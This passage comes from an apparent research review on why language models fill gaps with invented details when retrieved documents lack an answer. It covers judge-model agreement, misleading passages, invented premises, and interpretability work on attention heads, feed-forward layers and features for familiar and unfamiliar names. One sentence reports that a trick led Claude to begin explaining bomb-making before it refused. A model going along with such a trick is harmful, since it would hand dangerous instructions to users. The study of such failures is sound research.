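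Changing the judge also changed the comparison between the two models. On the default runs, the Haiku judge put Haiku 10 points ahead of Llama in parts handled correctly, with a 95% interval from 1 to 19 points. The Sonnet judge put Haiku 2 points behind, with an interval from 11 points behind to 8 ahead. The Haiku judge was grading its own answers, and those were the answers where Sonnet's count of additions exceeded Haiku's by the most. Haiku may be biased towards its own writing, or it may be lenient in general, combined with a difference in how the two models write. Mohammadi's data can't separate these explanations.

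Sonnet found more, but its verdicts aren't necessarily more accurate. Mohammadi graded three random samples of 30 parts without seeing the judge's verdicts. In the first round, before his rules had a category for additions to covered parts, he and the Haiku judge agreed on 28 of 30. After he added the category, they agreed on 18. With the final rules and the instructed answers, he agreed with Haiku on 20 and with Sonnet on 22, a difference too small to show much about which judge is more accurate.

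Raw counts like these flatter a judge, because two graders who choose labels at random will sometimes match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the graders agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance, given how often each grader uses each label. With 20 agreements out of 30, p_o is 0.67, so Mohammadi's κ of 0.52 implies a p_e of about 0.31. The judge's agreement was therefore only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. In the first round, κ was 0.89.

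The human grader was not fully reliable either. When Mohammadi reread his ten disagreements with the Haiku judge, he decided that the judge had missed three strengthened answers, that he had wrongly flagged three close paraphrases, that the judge's reading was better in two cases, and that two could go either way. Other people also find such judgements hard. Belem and colleagues asked 129 people which of two sentences expressed more certainty, and their agreement was about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One overall agreement score does not separate easy judgements, such as whether a model has answered a part of the question, from those that are partly a matter of opinion, such as whether "the score needed is 6.5" is an acceptable summary of "most programmes require 6.5".

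A judge model's performance on one task is also not a safe guide to its performance on another. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 judge models on three sets of graded answers, and Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on one set and twentieth on another. On the first of those sets, every judge's raw agreement with human graders was 34 to 41 points higher than its κ, which corrects for chance agreement. Chance may not explain the whole gap, because the raw figure leaves out ties.

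Mohammadi also tried RAGAS, an open-source tool that measures what share of an answer's statements the context supports. It gave all 20 answers in his sample less than full marks, including the five he considered clean. RAGAS counts "I don't have that information" as an unsupported statement and so penalises a model for admitting a gap, which makes it a poor fit for any test in which that is the right answer.

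The study has other weaknesses. One person wrote the questions, the reference texts and the grading rules, and did all the hand grading. The 30 cases come from only five questions, so they are not fully independent and the reported intervals are probably too narrow. Both judges are Anthropic models. With the instruction, Haiku scored close to the maximum when it judged its own answers, so comparing strong models would require harder cases, such as questions that combine two pieces of the material. The fall in gap-filling is large enough to be credible despite most of these weaknesses, but the exact rates and the ranking of the two models are not very reliable.

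### Material that is wrong instead of missing

An instruction to stay within the material protects a user only if the material is accurate. Setiawan tested this by replacing the correct answer in one passage with a false one of the same kind. In one example, Setiawan changed the name of a song's singer from Tami Lynn to Anne Archer but kept Lynn's birthplace and year of birth. The other four passages did not contain the answer, so nothing in the context contradicted the false name.

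Although the models were told to abstain if the context was insufficient, they answered 41.6% of the questions paired with a misleading passage. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted name and only 3% were correct. Telling the models to reason step by step about whether the context was sufficient lowered the answer rate only to 37.8%, and it made them decline more questions that they could have answered from good passages.

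Setiawan counts every answer in the misleading condition as a failure, which seems harsh. The prompt told the models to use only the context, so a model that answered "Anne Archer" followed the instruction, because the context supported that false answer. The models would seldom have known the right answer anyway, since they got just 12% of these questions right without documents. The other third of the answers, which matched neither the planted name nor the true one, are harder to excuse, although automatic matching may have misclassified a few.

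Using memory as a check makes the system reject many correct answers. In one version, each model also answered without documents, and the system abstained if a reasonably confident answer from memory disagreed with the answer from the passages. This cut the share of misleading questions that the system answered to 13.3%, but it also discarded about half of the answers that the models had got right from good passages, because small models' answers from memory are often wrong.

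Models may miss misleading evidence more often when it reads smoothly. With the explicit rule and the other prompts and checks taken together, the models abstained on 82% of the misleading questions from HotpotQA, where an answer depends on several linked facts, but on 52% of those from Natural Questions, where one fact is usually enough. Setiawan suggests that a swap in a chain of linked facts leaves inconsistencies the models can detect, while a simple passage still reads naturally after a swap.

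Conflicting evidence seems to cause similar trouble. According to Mohammadi's summary, the models tested on Zhang and Wu's Evidence Sufficiency Benchmark (2026) answered too readily when the evidence conflicted. The benchmark grades evidence on five levels, including partial support from which a reader could still infer the answer.

The question itself can also contain a false or unsupported fact. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) opens with an example in which a model answers two questions about the same passage on the Normans. When asked how many settlements the Normans controlled, the model replies that the passage doesn't give the number. When asked for the total population "given that the Normans controlled 12 settlements of 400 inhabitants", it multiplies the two numbers and answers 4,800.

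For the main experiment, Madiraju took school arithmetic problems and attached an invented premise to each question. Half of the premises supplied a number the model could use, such as a price of $3 for each item Jones sells. The other half were equally unsupported but useless for the calculation, such as Jones having been born in Ohio. When given the birthplace, one model replied that the problem contained no financial information and that it could not work out the total. When given the price, it multiplied 14 by $3 and answered $42 without commenting on where the price came from.

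Across four open models with 2 to 26 billion parameters, a usable premise made warnings that the question was unanswerable 8 to 30 percentage points less common, and answers 9 to 37 points more common. For the largest model, Gemma 4 26B, warnings fell from 91% to 79% and answers rose from 23% to 49% when the premise concerned someone in the problem. (A response can contain both a warning and an answer.) So a planted number reduced checking without eliminating it, even though the problem supported the number no better than it supported the birthplace.

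Madiraju offers an innocent interpretation of this. A user who writes "given that Jones sells each of them for $3" may want a calculation based on that assumption, and no prompt in the main experiment told the models to reject such assumptions. The results therefore don't show models failing a check that someone had requested. Some responses are harder to defend because they attributed the invented premise to the source, with openings such as "The passage states". The evidence from passages is also weaker than the Normans example suggests. When Madiraju asserted missing facts about encyclopedia passages, the smallest Gemma model's warning rate fell from 95% to 53%, but two Qwen models kept warning in at least 97% of cases.

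Madiraju also used the four models as judges of worked solutions, some with an invented fact inserted and some with a necessary step deleted. The largest model flagged 29% of the solutions with an invented fact, the smallest Gemma model 21%, and the two Qwen models less than 8%. None of the four flagged more than about 3% of the intact solutions. Only the largest model flagged invented facts much more often than deleted steps, which it flagged 5% of the time. Madiraju also tried to improve the smallest Gemma model's answers with a prompt telling it to label each question as one to answer, query or reject before responding. Accuracy on answerable questions instead fell from 61% to 39%, and correct rejections of contradictory questions fell from 30% to 5%. Madiraju tried only one such prompt on one small model, so a different wording might work better.

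## How retrieved text and stored knowledge compete inside the network

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can record the computation behind each word and change parts of it. Researchers have done this to find out why a model sometimes gives a remembered detail when the document it was given contains a different one, and why a page that is on topic but lacks the answer leads to more guessing than an unrelated page. Most of this research used documents that contained the answer, so only part of it applies to thin evidence.

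### Attention heads and feed-forward layers

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers, 32 of them in a small model such as Meta's Llama-2-7B. Each layer adds to these numbers, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

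Attention heads and feed-forward layers both add to the list of numbers the network keeps for each token. An attention head assigns a weight to each earlier token, then adds information from the heavily weighted ones to the current token's list. A retrieved document can affect the next word only through attention heads. A feed-forward layer works on one token at a time. It compares the token's list with thousands of patterns fixed during training and, where one matches, adds a set of numbers stored with that pattern. Interpretability researchers regard these layers as the main store of facts, though the layers have other functions too.

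The contributions add up to a score for each candidate word, and a word's probability is proportional to e raised to its score. Suppose the Harlow document gives 2003 for the move to York, but a mistaken article in the training text gave 2001. After "moved to York in", the attention heads might add 3 points to "2003" and the feed-forward layers 2 points to "2001". All else being equal, "2003" is then e^(3 − 2), or about 2.7, times as probable as "2001". If the feed-forward layers add 4 points instead, "2001" is about 2.7 times as probable as "2003", although the document hasn't changed. In real models, later layers respond to what earlier ones added, so the total doesn't split neatly into contributions from the document and from memory.

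A few attention heads seem to do much of the retrieval from the context. In *HeadMem* (2026), switching off 16 of a Llama model's 1,024 heads cut its score on a test with very long contexts from 82.5 to 54.4, while switching off random sets of 16 heads from the same layers gave a median of 79.3. The important heads worked largely by matching words. They gave extra weight to whatever came right after the question's words in the context, and they missed evidence that shared no word with the question.

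### ReDeEP's two scores

In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the influence of both retrieved text and stored knowledge while a model answers from documents. They studied Llama-2-7B-chat, a 2023 model, on RAGTruth, a collection of answers, news summaries and descriptions of data that people had checked against the sources. They concentrated on cases with accurate and relevant documents, so their results show memory overriding evidence and are less informative about what happens when evidence is thin. They counted both unsupported additions and contradictions as hallucinations, but their analysis does not separate the two.

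The external context score estimates how closely the model's output follows the text that a head attends to. For each token of the answer, the researchers took the 10% of context tokens with the highest attention weights and averaged their final-layer lists of numbers. They then compared this average, e, with the final-layer list for the current token, x:

E = (e · x) / (‖e‖ ‖x‖)

This is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Each head's score for an answer is the average over the answer's tokens.

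The parametric knowledge score estimates how much a feed-forward layer changes the prediction. The researchers converted the residual stream into word probabilities just before and just after the layer, as if the model had stopped there, and measured the distance between the two sets:

P = JSD(q(x_before) ‖ q(x_after))

Here q is the conversion to probabilities, and JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1 with base-2 logarithms. If a layer changes the prediction from 70% "2003" and 30% "2001" to 30% "2003" and 70% "2001", P is about 0.12. A layer that makes the opposite change, towards the document, gets the same score. P therefore measures how far a layer moves the prediction, but not the direction or whether a stored fact caused the move. Sun, Zang and colleagues call the scores proxies that may not be exact.

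### What went wrong in the hallucinated answers

Of the 1,024 attention heads, 1,006 had a higher average context score in truthful answers than in hallucinated ones. The late feed-forward layers, by contrast, had higher knowledge scores in hallucinated answers. The heads most closely linked to truthful answers tended to be copying heads, which make the tokens they attend to more likely to appear next. This tendency was only moderate, with correlations of 0.41 and 0.46 depending on how the researchers measured a head's connection to hallucination.

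A low context score could mean that a head attended to the wrong passage, or that the information was lost afterwards. To find out which, Sun, Zang and colleagues took hallucinated answers, found the passage that received the most attention, and asked GPT-4o whether it was relevant to the error. It was relevant in 77.5% of cases, so the model had usually located the right passage but failed to use it. The researchers suggest that other heads may suppress the copied information, but they did not test this.

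They tested whether the components they had picked out affect the output. They replaced the attention weights of 32 copying heads with random ones, and separately multiplied the output of five late feed-forward layers by ten. For comparison, they did the same to nearby heads and layers. They then measured the negative log-likelihood of the truthful answers, −log p, which rises as the probability p falls. Disturbing the selected components raised it significantly more than disturbing their neighbours.

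This is good evidence that these parts help produce truthful answers, but weaker evidence about ordinary hallucinations. A tenfold increase is far outside a layer's normal range, and making a true answer less likely doesn't show what the model would write instead. A correction method tested a gentler change, strengthening the copying heads and weakening the late layers whenever the scores suggest a likely hallucination. It reduced hallucinations somewhat, as judged by GPT-4o.

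When Llama could answer correctly without any documents, its late layers changed the prediction less than they did in hallucinated answers. The name "parametric knowledge score" is therefore a little misleading, because a high score doesn't mean that the model knows a lot about the subject. Perhaps the layers have little to change when the model's memory matches the document, and more when the model is guessing or remembers something different.

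The scores also predict hallucination only moderately well. Detectors are commonly measured by the chance that they rank a random hallucinated answer above a random truthful one, which is 0.50 for guessing. In the version of ReDeEP that scores passages instead of single tokens, this chance was 0.71 with the context score alone, 0.62 with the knowledge score alone, and 0.75 with both.

In *InterpDetect*, Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis with Qwen3-0.6b, a very small Alibaba model, on questions about company financial reports. Hallucinated answers again had lower context scores and higher knowledge scores in the late layers. They did not find the earlier connection with copying heads, so that part of the account may be specific to Llama models. They also used Qwen's scores to detect hallucinations in answers written by GPT-4.1 mini, and the results were comparable to those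 of several much larger detectors. This complicates the explanation, because Qwen's internal activity doesn't show what happened inside GPT-4.1 mini, so the scores must partly reflect how well the finished text matches its source.

### Turning the late layers down

In *ParamMute*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct causal test. They asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct each question five times without documents and kept the most common answer if it appeared at least three times. Two other models then checked whether that answer conflicted with a document containing the correct one. This gave the researchers a large set of questions for which they knew both the model's remembered answer and the answer supported by the document.

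The researchers first counted how many units in each feed-forward layer were active. For conflicting answers, activity was higher in a band of layers typically 60% to 85% of the way through the network. Larger Llama and Qwen models had the same pattern. The researchers then multiplied the output of the selected layers by a factor λ. At λ = 1 the model is unchanged, and at λ = 0 those layers contribute nothing. Lowering λ made the remembered wrong answers steadily less probable, and raising it to 1.25 made them more probable.

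Silencing whole layers could make almost any text less probable, so the effect on answers that agree with the document matters a great deal. *ParamMute* contradicts itself on this effect, reporting in one passage that these answers became easier to produce as λ fell and in another that they became slightly harder.

The tests of complete answers are clearer. These are averages over six sets of questions, all with a conflict between memory and document:

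| Version of the model | Answers matching the document | Answers matching the wrong memory |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.4% | 10.9% |
| Eight layers silenced | 68.6% | 6.3% |
| Trained to prefer documents | 69.5% | 7.0% |
| Both | 69.5% | 6.2% |

Silencing the layers reduced the use of wrong memories by about two fifths without any retraining. Training alone did nearly as well, and combining the two added little. The choice of layers had some effect, since 7.2% of answers still matched the wrong memory when Huang and colleagues combined training with silencing random layers. When they silenced ten or more of the most strongly linked layers, the model got much worse at using the document, so these layers can't be just a memory store.

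In all these tests, the document contained the answer, so a model that relied less on memory could find it there. A thin document would not contain the answer, and *ParamMute* doesn't show whether the model would then abstain or make a worse guess.

### Documents that lack the answer

Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, varied the documents they gave to Gemma3-27B, Llama 4 and Qwen3-Next-80B on four sets of questions. They sorted the questions by whether each model could answer them without retrieved documents. GPT-5 labelled the retrieved documents as relevant or distracting, where a distracting document is on topic but doesn't help to establish the answer. For a third condition, the researchers used documents retrieved for another, randomly chosen question.

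One question is who set fire to his guitar at the Monterey Pop festival in 1967. The relevant document names Jimi Hendrix. The distracting document promotes a music show and includes the phrase "smash it up, burn it up". It mentions Monterey Pop, July 1967 and the song "Magic Bus", but not Hendrix. The random document is about film casting in 1961.

The table shows how Gemma3-27B did on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions. A question is "known" if the model could answer it unaided and "unknown" otherwise.

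| Version and document | Unknown: wrong | Unknown: abstained | Known: correct | Known: wrong | Known: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned, random | 1.9% | 98.1% | 1.7% | 0.7% | 97.6% |
| Instruction-tuned, distracting | 25.1% | 74.2% | 8.5% | 29.7% | 61.8% |
| Base, random | 65.4% | 19.0% | 89.4% | 6.8% | 3.8% |
| Base, distracting | 72.4% | 12.8% | 79.5% | 15.8% | 4.7% |

On the unknown questions, the instruction-tuned model gave a wrong answer about thirteen times as often with a distracting document as with a random one. There were only 50 such questions, but the pattern held across all four question sets. Instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama 4 wrongly answered 23% to 62% of unknown questions with distracting documents, and 1% to 16% with random ones.

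The base model abstained much less often with either kind of document and usually gave an answer, right or wrong, so most of the abstaining must come from instruction tuning. The rate depends on the questions, though. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, the base model abstained on 35.8% of unknown questions when given random documents.

Instruction tuning also had a drawback. With a random document, the base model still answered 89.4% of the known questions correctly, while the tuned model answered 1.7%. This is desirable in an assistant that may answer only from its documents, but in a general chatbot, one irrelevant search result can keep the model from giving an answer it has stored.

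It is hard to say how much of this comes from the prompt. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) reports that a model told to answer only from the context abstained in all 147 runs with off-topic passages. The same model had answered 83.7% of the questions correctly without context, under a different instruction. A model that follows an instruction to use only the context will appear not to know answers it still has stored.

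### Why a near miss is riskier than an unrelated page

Yeh and Li also recorded the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt. Random documents shifted this state far from where it was without documents, and the models tended to abstain when the shift was large. This shift was mostly absent in the base models. Instruction tuning seems to have taught the models to decline to answer when a document obviously doesn't match the question.

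A distracting document produces a less obvious signal. In Llama 4, the states for random documents formed a separate group by layer 23. Those for relevant and distracting documents remained mixed until about layer 35 and were not fully separated even at the final layer. If a page with the answer and a page without it leave the network in similar states, the model is likely to start answering in both cases.

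The word-matching heads in *HeadMem* could be one reason for the similarity. A head that matches "Monterey" and "1967" will match them in the promotional text as easily as in the passage about Hendrix. In the promotional text, it then brings forward the words that follow, even though they don't answer the question. This is a guess, since no experiment has yet connected those heads to Yeh and Li's results.

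An on-topic page also contains plausible wrong answers. "Magic Bus" is a song by The Who, whose guitarist Pete Townshend smashed equipment at the same festival, so a model might well name him. This could explain why tuned Gemma, when given distracting documents, got wrong 29.7% of the questions whose answers it had in memory. Some of these errors may not be gap-filling, because GPT-5's label also covered documents that assert something false about the answer, and a model that repeats such a claim is giving an answer the document supports.

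Like Rayeed and colleagues' experiments with near-miss pages, these results may partly explain why Joren and colleagues saw models abstain less when they had documents. But Yeh and Li did not report how often the models abstained on unknown questions without documents, so it isn't clear whether a distracting page lowers abstention on those questions. A distracting page clearly raises abstention on known questions, which are by definition the ones a model answers correctly without documents. Gemma abstained on 61.8% of its known questions when it had a distracting page.

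Even with a relevant document, tuned Gemma abstained on only 7% of the unknown questions and answered 27.8% wrongly, slightly more than with distracting documents. Some of these errors probably came from insufficient context, because pages counted as relevant even if they contained just one step of a longer chain of facts.

Yeh and Li offer another explanation for such errors. In the later layers, the model's internal state with a relevant document moved back towards its state without documents, and they conclude that stored knowledge increasingly dominates there. This fits *ReDeEP* and *ParamMute*, but the measurement is indirect, and a small change in the internal state can evidently make a large difference to the answer. On the unknown questions, relevant documents raised tuned Gemma's share of correct answers from zero to 65.2%, even though the state had moved little.

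### How the model arrives at a particular value

None of this explains why a model would write "1987" and not "1992". Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, trace such choices to fragments of the prompt that are associated with a particular output. A fragment can consist of words that are far apart, as long as they come in the same order. The strength of its association with an output is:

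Ψ = log [P(output appears, given the fragment) / P(output appears)]

If a fragment makes an output three times as likely, Ψ is log 3, and if it makes no difference, Ψ is 0. Under the simplifying assumption that fragments act independently, their associations add up:

log P(output, given the prompt) = log P(output) + the sum of all the Ψ values

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities. Suppose that "1987" has a 1% chance of following "founded in" for companies in general. If "Instruments" triples this and "York company" triples it again, the result is the 9% in the earlier table about Harlow, even though the calculation used no facts about Harlow. Real fragments overlap, so the formula helps in thinking about the choice but can't give exact probabilities.

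A passing remark can make a wrong answer more likely. Sun, Gai and colleagues gave Olmo-7B, a small open model, text about a successful singer born in New York whose name begins with "El". Elvis Crespo fits, but the model produced Elton John, who is far more famous and was not born there. Adding that the singer never watched *The Lion King* made "Elton John" even more likely. He wrote songs for that film, so his name and its title occur together in the training text, and the "never" did not cancel the association. A retrieved page could presumably have the same effect by mentioning things connected with a wrong answer, though the researchers did not test retrieved documents.

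The researchers also asked GPT-4o to summarise a research paper and gave it only the paper's web address. It instead described *Adam*, a much better-known paper from the same year that introduced a popular method for training neural networks. To find the cause, they replaced parts of the prompt and searched for the fragment most strongly tied to the error. GPT-4o still named *Adam* when the prompt contained only pieces of the address and a sentence about a cat jumping over the moon. The address apparently suggested a machine-learning paper of a certain date, and the model supplied the most famous one.

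On a larger set of errors, the team kept half of each prompt, replaced the rest with other text, and counted how often the same error recurred. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the error recurred 46.5% of the time when the team used its own method to select the fragments to keep, compared with 19.8% for the best standard method for finding influential words.

Olmo's training text is public, so the researchers could also look for the source of the associations. For each fragment and error, they calculated how often documents containing the fragment also contained the erroneous output. This frequency correlated with how reliably the fragment triggered the error (0.72). The result strongly supports the idea that filled-in values follow co-occurrence patterns in the training data, although a correlation can't show that a particular document caused a particular error.

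Training also favours common associations over rare ones. Sun, Gai and colleagues show, for a simplified transformer, that the correction a fragment of text can receive is limited by how often it occurs, multiplied by how far the model's prediction is from the true frequency. The true founding year of a small firm may occur only once, and getting it wrong barely affects the model's overall performance in training. Patterns shared by many similar firms occur far more often, so they are likely to determine the year the model gives.

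According to *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024), correct completions can come from shallow cues, such as words shared between question and answer, a person's name, or the wording of the prompt. A model might guess from an Italian-sounding name that someone was born in Italy, and often be right without having stored anything about that person. A correct detail that is missing from the document is therefore weak evidence that the model remembered it.

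## How a model comes to answer when it could decline

In Yeh and Li's experiments, instruction-tuned models usually declined when a retrieved page was obviously useless but often guessed when it was on topic. Other researchers have looked inside networks for the signals that make a model more likely to answer or decline. Most of them used short questions about people and things on which the model had little information, with no documents in the context, so their results apply only indirectly to retrieved text.

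### Declining by default

The best-known account is *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. Single neurons tend to respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute for the model's feed-forward layers, built from 30 million "features" that are easier for people to label. One feature might be active whenever the text concerns basketball. The researchers then traced which features had strengthened or weakened others as the model produced a particular word.

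One test name was Michael Batkin, a person Claude has no information about. When Claude had to continue the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball", but when a user asked the assistant which sport he plays, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him.

In the assistant's case, features related to sport still pushed towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed them. Features that are active in almost any conversation between a user and the assistant provided part of this group's input, so declining seems to be Claude's default. Features for unfamiliar names also contributed, and they too seem to be active by default whenever a name appears.

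A familiar name activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group. The study compared four names:

| Question about | "Can't answer" features | Claude's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin | Active | Apologises and names no sport |
| Michael Jordan | Inactive or weaker | "Basketball" |
| Josh Batson, one of the study's authors | Active | Declines to name a paper he wrote |
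| Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher | Partly suppressed | Names a paper he did not write |

Lindsey and colleagues also changed the features directly. When they strengthened the known-answer features during the Batkin question, Claude named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they weakened the same features during the Jordan question, it sometimes gave words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" instead of "Basketball".

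The Karpathy reply is the most relevant to gap-filling. Claude wrongly credited him with "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper by other people. Several of the features that had responded to Michael Jordan were also active here, though more weakly, and they inhibited the "can't answer" features. When the researchers suppressed these shared features strongly enough, Claude declined. Claude evidently had the information that Karpathy works on deep learning, which is probably why its guess was so plausible, but it lacked the particular fact the user wanted. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, therefore isn't quite right for this case when it describes such errors as ones where Claude recognizes a name but knows nothing else about the person. The shared features seem to respond to how familiar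 a name is, which is only a rough guide to whether the model can answer a given question.

This account rests on a few worked examples. The tracing method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and they had to push the features far beyond their usual activity to get interesting effects. Contrary to one prediction, activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make Claude decline the Jordan question. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

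### From bare questions to thin documents

The same mechanism may contribute to gap-filling from thin documents, but this is an inference, since none of the four questions came with retrieved text. For example, a user might supply a page about Siemens and ask when one of its small subsidiaries opened, a date the page doesn't give. The name Siemens is familiar from training, so it could suppress the model's tendency to decline even if the model has no memory of the date either.

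Harlow Instruments is a harder case because its name is unfamiliar. A page of details about the firm would have to make the model treat the name as familiar, and the Claude study doesn't show whether text in the context can do that. If it can, that would help explain why models guessed when given on-topic pages in Yeh and Li's experiments.

The account also doesn't yet explain how instructions affect gap-filling. When Mohammadi added one instruction and kept the names and texts the same, Claude Haiku 4.5 almost stopped filling gaps. Presumably the instruction acts on something like the "can't answer" features, but nobody in these studies traced how.

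In a longer answer, the model may reach the gap in the middle of a sentence, as it did after "founded in". Another example from the same research suggests that declining is harder by then. After a trick led Claude to start explaining how to make a bomb, it refused only once it had finished the sentence. Anthropic attributes the delay partly to features that promote grammatical, consistent text.

### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

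Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if the model got them all wrong, and they left out the rest.

To find the features, they used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a token's list of numbers, x, as a sum of a few components:

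x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Each d is one feature's fixed direction, each a is that feature's current activity (usually zero), and b is a constant. For every feature, the researchers subtracted the share of known entities on which it was active from the share of unknown entities on which it was active. The best features distinguished known from unknown entities across all four kinds. One was active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", and another on the real names these imitate.

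Steering means adding a multiple of one of the directions, αd, to x while the model runs. Adding the unknown-entity direction made Gemma 2 2B decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. The model declined much less often when the researchers altered its weights so that it could no longer write in that direction. It normally declined a question about an invented player, Wilson Brown, but made up an answer when the researchers added the known-entity direction. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

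The autoencoder learned these features from the base model, yet they also changed the instruction-tuned model's behaviour. A base model therefore probably already distinguishes familiar from unfamiliar names, and instruction tuning connects that distinction to declining. This fits Claude's guess of pickleball when it was only continuing a text. Ferrando and colleagues also found that the unknown-entity direction reduced certain heads' attention to the name. These heads normally fetch stored facts about the entity, so the same signal may make the model both more likely to decline and less likely to recall those facts.

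### Steering a feature and relying on it

A model may respond to a strong push on a feature without using that feature in its normal operation. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested this with the same features in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B. They first repeated the steering on 400 questions about unknown entities, and abstentions rose from 132 to 316. (The original scoring method, which searched for set phrases, would have given 369.)

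The steering was extremely strong, though. At the last token of the name, the unknown-entity feature had a median score of about 5 and never exceeded 32 in normal use. Steering raised it to about 118. Che and Li then took another 400 questions and set the feature to chosen values at that one token:

| Value of the feature | Abstentions out of 400 |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 148 |
| 15.5, high but natural | 154 |
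| 117.8, the value that steering reaches | 196 |

The natural value added six abstentions, which could easily be chance. Even the extreme value added only 48, compared with 184 for full steering. Full steering also altered every later token of the prompt, so much of its effect probably comes from those changes.

In a further test, the researchers paired each question about an unknown entity with a similar one about a known entity and swapped the feature's values. If the feature carries the difference between the two, a known entity with an unknown entity's value should make the model decline about as often as an unknown entity does. The measure is:

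installation = (abstention on known entities after the swap − before the swap) / (abstention on unknown entities − abstention on known entities, both before the swap)

A result of 1 would mean the feature accounts for the whole difference. The removal test does the reverse. It gives unknown entities the values of known ones, and the numerator is the fall in abstention. The researchers ran both tests on the two published features and also tested a broader "direction", the average difference between the model's internal states for known and unknown entities.

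| What the researchers swapped | Installation | Removal |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Known-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Broader direction, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Broader direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 |

Gemma declined 41 more of the 148 unknown questions than of the known ones, so 0.12 of that gap is about five questions. None of the four results for the single features differed reliably from zero. The broader direction had larger effects, but they differed between models. Adding it was nearly enough to make Llama decline, yet removing it had little effect, perhaps because other parts of the network carry the same information. In Gemma, removing it had a much larger effect than adding it.

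A test that used two names for the same thing had a similar result. The model was 11.2 percentage points more accurate when a question used a common name, such as the video game title *Battlefield Play4Free*, than when it used a rare one, such as "BFP4F". Copying the model's whole internal state from the common name to the rare one recovered 10.6 of those points, while copying only the known-entity feature recovered none.

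So the network holds useful information about a name at that token, but the published features carry very little of it. These features track familiarity well, and strong interventions on them change the output, but neither fact shows that the model normally depends on them. The same doubt applies to the Claude interventions, which also needed unnaturally high strengths, although Che and Li did not test Claude.

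### Models that answer by default

Not every model seems to decline by default. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, asked three small models 784 factual questions about well-known facts, obscure facts, and events after the models' training data ended. Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B answered 235 correctly, declined 147 and got 402 wrong. All 147 refusals were on questions about recent events, which nearly always mentioned a year. Qwen answered every question about earlier facts and got 156 of them wrong. It seems to have learned to decline in response to dates more than to gaps in its knowledge.

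Kazei found that a simple classifier could read Qwen's internal state just before the first word of its response and predict whether it would refuse or give a wrong answer. This classifier was 7.4 percentage points more accurate than the best one that had only information about the question. The advantage was 16.3 points for Gemma 2 2B, but a doubtful 2.2 points for Llama 3.2 3B.

A search through 32,768 features of Qwen found one that closely matched the opening words of its refusals, typically "As of my knowledge cutoff", but none that matched invention. The features most associated with wrong answers reflected the topic or phrasing of the question. Kazei concludes that Qwen answers by default and that the same process produces an invented answer when the fact is missing. This is the reverse of the Claude account. However, the search covered only one layer, and the features reproduced only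 about half of the variation in Qwen's internal states, so a marker for invention could exist in the other half.

Steering Qwen mostly changed how its replies began. With a push towards refusal almost as large as the internal state itself, 97% of the replies that had been wrong began with typical refusal wording, but only 30% ended as refusals. The others went on to answer. Forcing the model to begin with those words, without changing its internal state, had about the same effect. A strong push in the opposite direction turned 77% of refusals into wrong answers and left 93% of correct answers correct. Each of these groups had only 30 questions, but the pattern suggests that the signal controls whether Qwen starts to decline and has little to do with what it knows. Such a signal would be of limited use for a gap that appears halfway through a company profile.

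Llama 3.2 3B declined 475 of the 487 questions about recent events that it failed to answer correctly, while Qwen declined 147 of 393. Since the models had similar overall accuracy, Kazei suggests that whether a model answers or declines by default depends on its training after pretraining.

The Polish language model Bielik is an extreme case. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested four versions with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters on famous, obscure and invented athletes, cities, writers and musicians. One measure of familiarity was how concentrated a layer's activity was in a few neurons. If aᵢ is the activity of neuron i, its share is pᵢ = aᵢ² / Σaⱼ², and the concentration is Σpᵢ². This is 1 when a single neuron has all the activity and 0.01 when a hundred share it equally. This measure or a related one, whichever did better, separated famous names from invented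 ones with a score of 0.95 to 1.00 in every version and subject, where 0.5 is chance. Odd spellings in the invented names can't explain this, because the measures separated famous athletes from real but obscure ones just as well.

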